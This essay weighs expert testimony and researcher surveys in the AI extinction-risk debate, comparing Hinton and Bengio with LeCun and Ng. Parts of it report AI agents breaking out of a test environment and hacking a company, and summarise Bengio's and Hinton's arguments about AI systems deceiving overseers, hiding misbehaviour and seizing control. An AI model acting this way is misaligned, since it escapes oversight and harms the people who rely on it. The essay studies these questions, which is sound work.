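# Expert opinion as evidence in the AI extinction-risk debate: Hinton and Bengio versus LeCun and Ng

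## Who disagrees, and what each of them claims

The AI extinction-risk debate is about whether artificial intelligence could cause the death of all humans, and how likely that is. A small circle of philosophers and computer scientists had discussed the question for years before it reached newspapers and legislatures in 2023, when some of the people who built modern AI began to warn of the risk. Nobody has observed such an extinction and no accepted model gives its probability, so legislators, journalists and voters rely on what researchers believe.

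Citing these experts in this way is an appeal to authority, which means supporting a claim by citing who believes it. Such appeals are not generally wrong. For example, most people who accept that smoking causes cancer have never read a study of it. An appeal to authority becomes a fallacy when the person cited is not reliable on the claim at issue, or when someone treats the citation as proof. Such appeals are a problem in the extinction-risk debate because authorities of comparable standing contradict each other.

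Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, helped establish the standard method for training these networks and has since won a Nobel Prize. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, did early work on neural networks that model language. LeCun developed the networks that made machine vision practical, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) observed in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. Andrew Ng, who sides with LeCun, has not won a Turing Award, but he helped start Google Brain, for years Google's main deep-learning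 group, and the online-teaching company Coursera.

### The 2023 Statement

The best-known document on the alarmed side is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton is listed first among the signatories and Bengio second, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then university scientists such as Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Barto. The signatories listed as "other notable figures" include Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a member of the US Congress. LeCun and Ng did not sign.

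A person who signs the statement accepts only that some extinction risk from AI exists, that people can reduce it, and that reducing it belongs in the same rank as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1% can sign beside one who puts it at 50%. It also gives no date or mechanism. One signatory may fear a system that escapes control, and another may fear a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. Signing doesn't commit anyone to a policy either, and the company heads who signed went on building larger models.

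The Center for AI Safety said openly that it wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. It thus designed the Statement as an appeal to authority, and the list of signatories matters as much as the sentence they signed. The list is decent evidence that many well-informed people do not regard the risk as negligible, but it cannot support the stronger claims that people sometimes base on it, such as that experts expect extinction.

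### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton's early remarks were cautious. In an interview from the first months of 2023, transcribed in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he joked that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and would go no further than "not inconceivable". He worried about a political system in which a good outcome "needs everybody to be sensible". Later that year he quit Google to speak more freely about AI's risks, according to Fortune. By late 2024 he was telling the BBC that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20%, according to HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years*. Asked at the end of 2025 whether he had grown more or less worried since leaving Google, he said "I'm probably more worried", because progress had been even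 faster than he had expected (Fortune, 2025).

Hinton's most quoted statement comes from a BBC interview in September 2026, and headlines made it sound firmer than it was. The interviewer asked whether he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, a figure an Anthropic safety researcher had put forward that week. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," Hinton said, adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes both remarks but says he endorsed a probability of *over* 10%, although he had only accepted someone else's number as reasonable.

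Hinton's timeline shows the change in his view more clearly. He told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). A 10% chance within ten years is a graver forecast than a 10 to 20% chance within thirty, because spread evenly it comes to about 1% a year, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7%.

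Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure for the risk in September 2026. He said it was based on neither science nor research, and that a number is not scientific just because a scientist says it. Hinton conceded most of this in an interview with the Guardian, reported in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. He had already told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

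So Huang is right about the number, and Hinton more or less agrees. But Hinton also told the BBC that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody knows how to make the estimate. The fairest reading is that he firmly believes the risk is not small but is less sure of its size. He acts on that firm belief. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

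Hinton's main reason for concern is that an AI system much more capable than its makers might take control from them without malice, "because that's the way to get stuff done", as he put it in an interview summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Developers give a system a goal, the system works out subgoals that help to reach it, and gaining control is useful for almost any goal. In his example, a moderately intelligent system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. He therefore grants that greater intelligence could make such a system safer if human well-being were its main concern, but he thinks that present systems lack that concern. He also argues from precedent that there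 are very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one.

Bengio came to a similar position in 2023. He had expected human-level AI to be decades away or more, but after the release of ChatGPT he concluded that it might be much closer. He signed the Statement that spring. By May 2026 he was warning of human extinction within ten years, caused by machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put it in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

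Of the four, Bengio has given the most detailed account of a mechanism. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he tried to explain a run of incidents from that summer. The worst began in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Bengio's explanation, developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and since people write in pursuit of goals, the model picks up patterns that carry those goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. The resulting model behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded. Bengio says that behaving this way is enough for his argument, which doesn't require the system to be conscious. A larger model, trained for longer, is better at finding actions that serve its goals. Staying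 in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it serve nearly any goal, so he argues that we should expect a capable goal-seeker to do these things even though nobody asked for them.

He infers from this that misbehaviour could worsen as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models. Later in the post, as 董 reported in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, he warned that current efforts to correct bad behaviour may merely hide it, by selecting for systems that cheat without getting caught. Bengio labels these claims as hypotheses. They explain why an AI agent might deceive its overseers, but concluding that everyone would die requires further premises about how capable such systems will become and whether anybody could stop them.

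### LeCun and Ng

LeCun calls the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in the headline of a Fortune story, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). He argued in the story that people were trying to judge the safety of a machine that did not exist. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets had not yet been invented, he said, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

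By January 2026 LeCun had a second argument. He said at Davos that large language models, which underlie all the leading systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the danger might come later, but he does expect human-level AI to arrive by some other route, and his confidence about those later systems still rests on the turbojet analogy.

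In 2026 LeCun also began to stress that warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said that some high-school students had become depressed over them. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether the fears are correct. He has not given a probability of doom, and told Axios that any figure is a wild guess, but he said doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

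His fullest recent statement is the October 2026 interview with Forlini. He said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environments were leaky and badly designed.

Hinton similarly complains that present systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He and LeCun describe the agents in nearly the same way but disagree about what follows. LeCun sees an engineering fault of the kind that engineers find and fix, as they did with jet engines. Hinton told the Guardian that AI differs from other technologies because humanity gets no second chance if it goes wrong and takes over. Jet engines became safe partly because some of them failed and people lived to study the wreckage. Whether the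 turbojet is a good model for AI depends on whether anyone would survive to study the first serious failure of a highly capable system. LeCun's interview contains no argument on this point.

At first, Ng struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", as he told his newsletter's readers in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a week after the Statement appeared. He accepted other risks, such as bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power, and thought the benefits far larger. He also found merit in the argument that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, as cars and elevators once did. But he noted that this time the fear had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Because he held some of them in high regard, he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and talk to people who saw the danger.

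By December 2023, Ng was no longer puzzled. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a US Senate forum that month that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. The 10% that Hinton finds reasonable is a million times higher, and it covers only a decade. With eight billion people alive, Ng's figure implies an expected 800 deaths per century, and nobody who believed that would rank the problem with nuclear war. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking them for its own ends. His underlying reason is still the one in the 2023 letter, that he can see no path from AI to extinction. The strength of that reason depends on how hard he has looked, and on what he makes of the paths that Hinton and Bengio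 have since described.

### Two appeals to authority

Each side can also argue from who agrees with it. On the alarmed side the argument runs as follows.

1. Hinton and Bengio are among the most eminent founders of modern AI.
2. They believe that AI poses a serious extinction risk.
3. If the most eminent founders of a field believe that it poses a serious danger, the danger is probably real.
4. So AI probably does pose a serious extinction risk.

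Journalists rely on this argument whenever they base a story on the speaker's eminence, as in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Premises 1 and 2 are true, but LeCun fits the description in premise 1 as well as Bengio does, and he believes the opposite. A defender of the argument must therefore explain why two laureates outweigh one, or why these two are better judges, and either explanation relies on more than eminence.

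The sceptics' argument appeals to numbers.

1. Most machine-learning researchers are not alarmed about extinction.
2. If most researchers in a field are not alarmed about a danger that some attribute to it, others can discount the alarm.
3. So others can discount the alarm about extinction.

Ng's June 2023 letter contains a version of this, which he credits to Chris Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing. Manning argued that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" who are busy building useful software and do not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and this majority is hard to use as evidence for it because its members have not said what they think. Manning's claim also does not by itself establish the conclusion, because the majority's belief, by Ng's account, that "the risks can be mitigated" is shared by everyone who signed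 a statement calling for their mitigation.

The first premises of the two arguments can both be true, since the founders could be alarmed while most of their colleagues are calm. In that case, the general rules (premise 3 in the founders' argument, premise 2 in the sceptics') would support opposite conclusions, and at least one of them would have to be rejected or qualified.

Ng and Hinton have both given some weight to their colleagues' opinions. After talking in June 2023, both said that AI scientists should seek a consensus on risk like the one climate scientists have reached on global warming. In calling for a consensus, Ng concedes that expert opinion is relevant, and Hinton that the word of a few founders is not enough. The comparison also sets a demanding standard, since climate scientists' agreement is good evidence because they reached it by checking one another's measurements and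 models over decades.

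## What surveys show about the rest of the field

The sceptics rely on the premise that most machine-learning researchers are not alarmed about extinction, and people have cited polls in support of it since 2016. That year Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers honoured by the association. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which he defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as roughly an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None of them expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, and the headline was that the experts don't think superintelligent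 AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who later signed the 2023 Statement, pointed out in a reply in the same magazine that the poll had not asked fellows whether they thought superintelligence was dangerous. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 could still be very worried about it. Only the quarter who answered "never" had given a reason not to worry about superintelligence, and their answer did not cover other ways AI might kill people. The poll is decent evidence that senior researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was a long way off, but very weak evidence about whether they thought it was dangerous.

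### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked researchers the missing question four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey, the largest with published results, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded. The team offered every participant $50 because a small pilot had shown that paying people raised the response rate considerably. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

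Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. For one, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then indicated how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among a range of outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

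The other question had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the deadline, as the table shows.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
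| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances causing" it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same if the most worried respondent says 90% instead of 30%, while the mean rises. For example, five respondents who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as in the second row of the table. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks than the statement that "AI researchers put the risk at 16%", which reports an average that few of them hold.

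The typical respondent puts the risk at about 5%. This fits poorly with both the claim that most AI researchers expect a disaster and the claim that most dismiss the danger. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Someone who agreed with Ng's estimate of one in 10 million would have entered zero, but 58% of respondents, including nearly half of the optimists, put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, the figure that Hinton called not unreasonable, although his figure covers only the next decade and theirs a century or longer.

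Most of the field is "not alarmed", as the sceptics claim, if that means expecting things to go well. But many in that majority also think there is a real chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't follow that others can discount the alarm.

The 2023 respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A researcher who held that view in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and Etzioni would have counted them among the unworried.

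Some of the other answers favour the sceptics. Over half of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, respondents thought the least likely was taking actions to attain power, the behaviour that Hinton and Bengio fear most. But 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now.

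The results also show no surge of alarm after ChatGPT, which changed Bengio's mind. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at everything moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the averages on the direct extinction questions hardly changed. Unlike Bengio, most researchers evidently did not conclude that a nearer date makes the danger greater.

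It is unclear whether they have since come to share his view. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog had not published them by January 2026, and they do not appear to have come out since. The best figures on what AI researchers think about extinction are therefore three years old and predate all the incidents that Bengio and LeCun were arguing about in 2026.

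### Criticisms of the survey

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually worried, which would skew the results (non-response bias). Some anecdotal evidence supports this. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, said he read the questions and declined because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that such surveys attract junior people who are keen to have their voices heard.

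Grace (2025) gives the fullest reply in *FAQ*, a long post on the survey's methods. She argues that the extinction questions could not easily have put people off starting the survey, because the invitation didn't mention them, and that few quit on reaching them, since 95% of those who answered anything finished. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. However, women responded less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, though they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

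Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times, so they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about it. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as the whole group's.

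That settles the suspicion that AI-safety enthusiasts produced the 5% figure, but it doesn't address people like Dietterich, who refused to take the survey because they objected to it. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that such objectors might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts that there are so many. If there were, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered zero, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. According to Grace, the answer at that percentile is also 5%. The median would be much lower only if non-respondents differed from respondents far more than anyone has shown.

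This defence suggests that the sample is probably not skewed, but if people who have barely thought about a subject give the same median as everyone else, that median may not reflect much reasoning. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis", and notes that nobody asked them to justify their predictions.

In 2023, the three versions of the extinction question together drew 2,637 answers, so another complaint, that only a handful of people answered, no longer applies. It had some basis in 2022, when the two direct questions drew 149 and 162 answers. Those numbers were small because the software gave each question to a random subset of respondents, not because the others skipped it. A random subset gives noisier results than the full group, but not biased ones.

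Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money went to paying respondents. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if that meant being obliged to introduce it.

 

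Funding could still influence which questions a survey includes, but the wording is public, so it is more useful to examine that directly. Dietterich objects that some questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run impact does this, but the three direct questions don't, and they produced higher averages, so the assumption can't explain the results. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey's extinction questions specify no mechanism. He is right, and the 2023 Statement doesn't specify one either.

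A worse problem is that the wording combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A world in which eight billion people survive under the rule of machines would count. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She also concedes that there is some evidence the share is low, because some respondents wrote that they were thinking of other outcomes. Extinction alone can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment, so the typical respondent's estimate for extinction is at most 5% and may be much lower. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity misreported the result.

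An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) suggests that estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. Some of the college graduates in the study simply gave a probability. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of almost a million. A reduction of that size would turn the AI Impacts median of 5% into roughly one in 20 million, which is close to Ng's figure. If researchers react in the same way, the gap between Ng and his colleagues could be largely due to how the question is asked.

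Grace doubts that asking for a percentage inflates the estimates. Somebody who believes the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. And if seeing other small risks made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about AI should give the lowest numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. She also knows of only one observation of the effect. These points are reasonable, but the worry remains because AI Impacts' own respondents are sensitive to wording on other subjects. They put the automation of all *tasks* at 2047 and of all *occupations* at 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. The safest reading is that the survey reliably shows that most researchers don't regard the risk as negligible when asked for a percentage, but that the percentage itself is unreliable.

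### Surveys since 2023

The sceptics' best recent evidence is a mid-2024 survey by a team at University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, about 4% of the 99,516 invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The team concludes that researchers see AI as a much more normal technology than the public debate suggests.

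This repeats Etzioni's mistake in a milder form. A question about a person's greatest worry shows how they rank their worries, and a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The categories also split up related fears. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what people want), and some of those who named malicious use may have had engineered viruses in mind. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them. Still, the survey supports Manning's picture of a quiet majority busy with other things, since few researchers bring up extinction unprompted.

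O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, regularly asks AI experts for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. According to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

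| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining the scenarios into a single figure requires knowing how likely each one is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, on average, although a commenter on that post argued that it misreported the answers. If those odds are right and the risk under the remaining, moderate scenario is between the risks under the other two, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it is close to the AI Impacts figure.

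However, the two numbers measure different things. The panel would count a pandemic that killed a billion people as a catastrophe, but AI Impacts would not count it as extinction or disempowerment. A bloodless takeover by machines would count only for AI Impacts. Both figures include extinction within a few years along with other outcomes, so each is an upper bound on extinction risk rather than an estimate of it.

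Definitions matter even more for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. This isn't directly comparable to the panel's 1%, because the threshold was far lower, at around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could meet it through financial losses alone.

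In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster, so a majority for slowing down would be a considerable change. But the new survey is hard to trace, and the percentage means little without the sample, the response rate and the wording. A majority of people at an AI safety workshop would be a very different finding from a majority of 20,000 conference authors. The two results also may not be directly comparable, because AI Impacts asked about the speed of AI progress in general, and a researcher could want that to continue while wanting a handful of companies to slow down.

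## How to test whether these researchers are experts on extinction risk

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between rival experts while remaining a layperson. Such a person can't simply check the answer, since anyone able to do that wouldn't need the experts. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help instead:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
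2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what people qualified to judge the experts think of them, including the degrees and prizes they have awarded;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Prizes don't help much, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share the same one, and they won it for making neural networks work. Head counts are ambiguous, as the surveys showed, and their value depends on whether the people counted reached their views independently. The arguments are more useful. Goldman says that a layperson often can't judge an expert's premises, but can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. In this debate each side has left a major objection unanswered. LeCun didn't explain in his October interview how engineers would learn from a failure that nobody survived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson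 Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that he has "never, ever seen" anyone in the alarmed camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

Interests and track records remain on Goldman's list. But he defines an expert in a domain as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. One should therefore ask whether either Hinton or LeCun is an expert on extinction at all before asking which of them is the better one.

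*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, disputes that laypeople reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts. But even if the tests can't determine which side to believe, they can show which parts of a researcher's testimony to trust.

### Knowledge of the question

To predict that AI will kill everyone, a person has to judge whether training will give AI systems dangerous goals, how capable the systems will become, whether people could stop them, and whether anyone would survive. Researchers learn a lot about the first question by building neural networks, something about the second, and very little about the last two, which depend on biology, war, infrastructure and government. Marcus says that the people who warn of extinction seem to know nothing about how war works, even though they are in effect predicting a war between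 humans and machines.

The same limit applies to LeCun and Ng. When LeCun says that engineers will make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, he is predicting how companies and regulators will behave under commercial pressure. His work on machine vision gives him no special insight into that.

Perhaps the real experts are the people who have studied the risk itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how many AI researchers have done so. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person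 can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea, central to Hinton's and Bengio's arguments, that certain subgoals serve nearly any goal. Yet 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

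The least worried respondents also tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

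His data don't establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (r = −0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that Field held. Presumably many of them learned the vocabulary because they were worried enough to work on AI safety.

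Field ran one experiment that could have revealed a causal effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and asked for their views before and after. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and the reading took just five minutes. A longer course of study might still change minds, but nobody has shown that it would.

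A person can also know a field's concepts without knowing whether its claims are true. Astrologers know the terms of astrology better than astronomers do. Goldman distinguishes people who know the state of a debate from people who know the answer. A well-read AI safety researcher knows the state of the debate, but it is unclear whether anyone knows the answer. Ignorance of the field's concepts can't explain the split among the famous researchers, since LeCun argued about instrumental convergence with Bengio and Stuart Russell online in 2019.

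### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, and no one would survive to check a correct prediction of it. The nearest substitute is a record of predictions about AI that can already be checked.

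Hinton famously told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added, "It might be 10 years" (quoted in The New Republic). Bengio was on stage with him, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback. Ten years later radiologists are thriving, and their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton has since told the New York Times he spoke too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

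Hinton's defence is partly fair, since AI did become useful for reading scans. But his mistake was to infer what would happen to a profession from what the technology could do, and a forecast of extinction requires a much larger inference of the same kind.

LeCun has made the opposite mistake by underestimating language models, whose limits are one of his main reasons for calm. Around 2024 he wrote, in a post that Gizmodo quoted, that AI systems need internal models of the world to reason and plan, and that current language models "do not have this ability, nor anything close to it". In July 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems demand long chains of reasoning. LeCun (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, concedes that he was surprised at how well a simple form of prediction works for text. He can still say that these systems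 understand the physical world poorly, which was the other half of his complaint.

One bad prediction each proves little, because anyone who speaks in public for decades will have made some. A fairer test has many people answer the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Since nobody can wait until 2100 to hand out prizes, the institute scored the long-range questions partly by how well participants predicted one another's answers. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported these medians for AI:

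| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Neither group's estimates support the best-known figures in the public debate. The superforecasters' 0.38% is tens of thousands of times higher than Ng's one in 10 million, and the experts' 1.1% by 2050 is far below the 10% within a decade that Hinton finds reasonable. But both groups answered before ChatGPT's release and might answer differently now.

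The two groups did not disagree mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high. Both groups still said they would spend the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks on risks from AI.

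The superforecasters had built their reputation mostly on politics and economics, not technology. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate.

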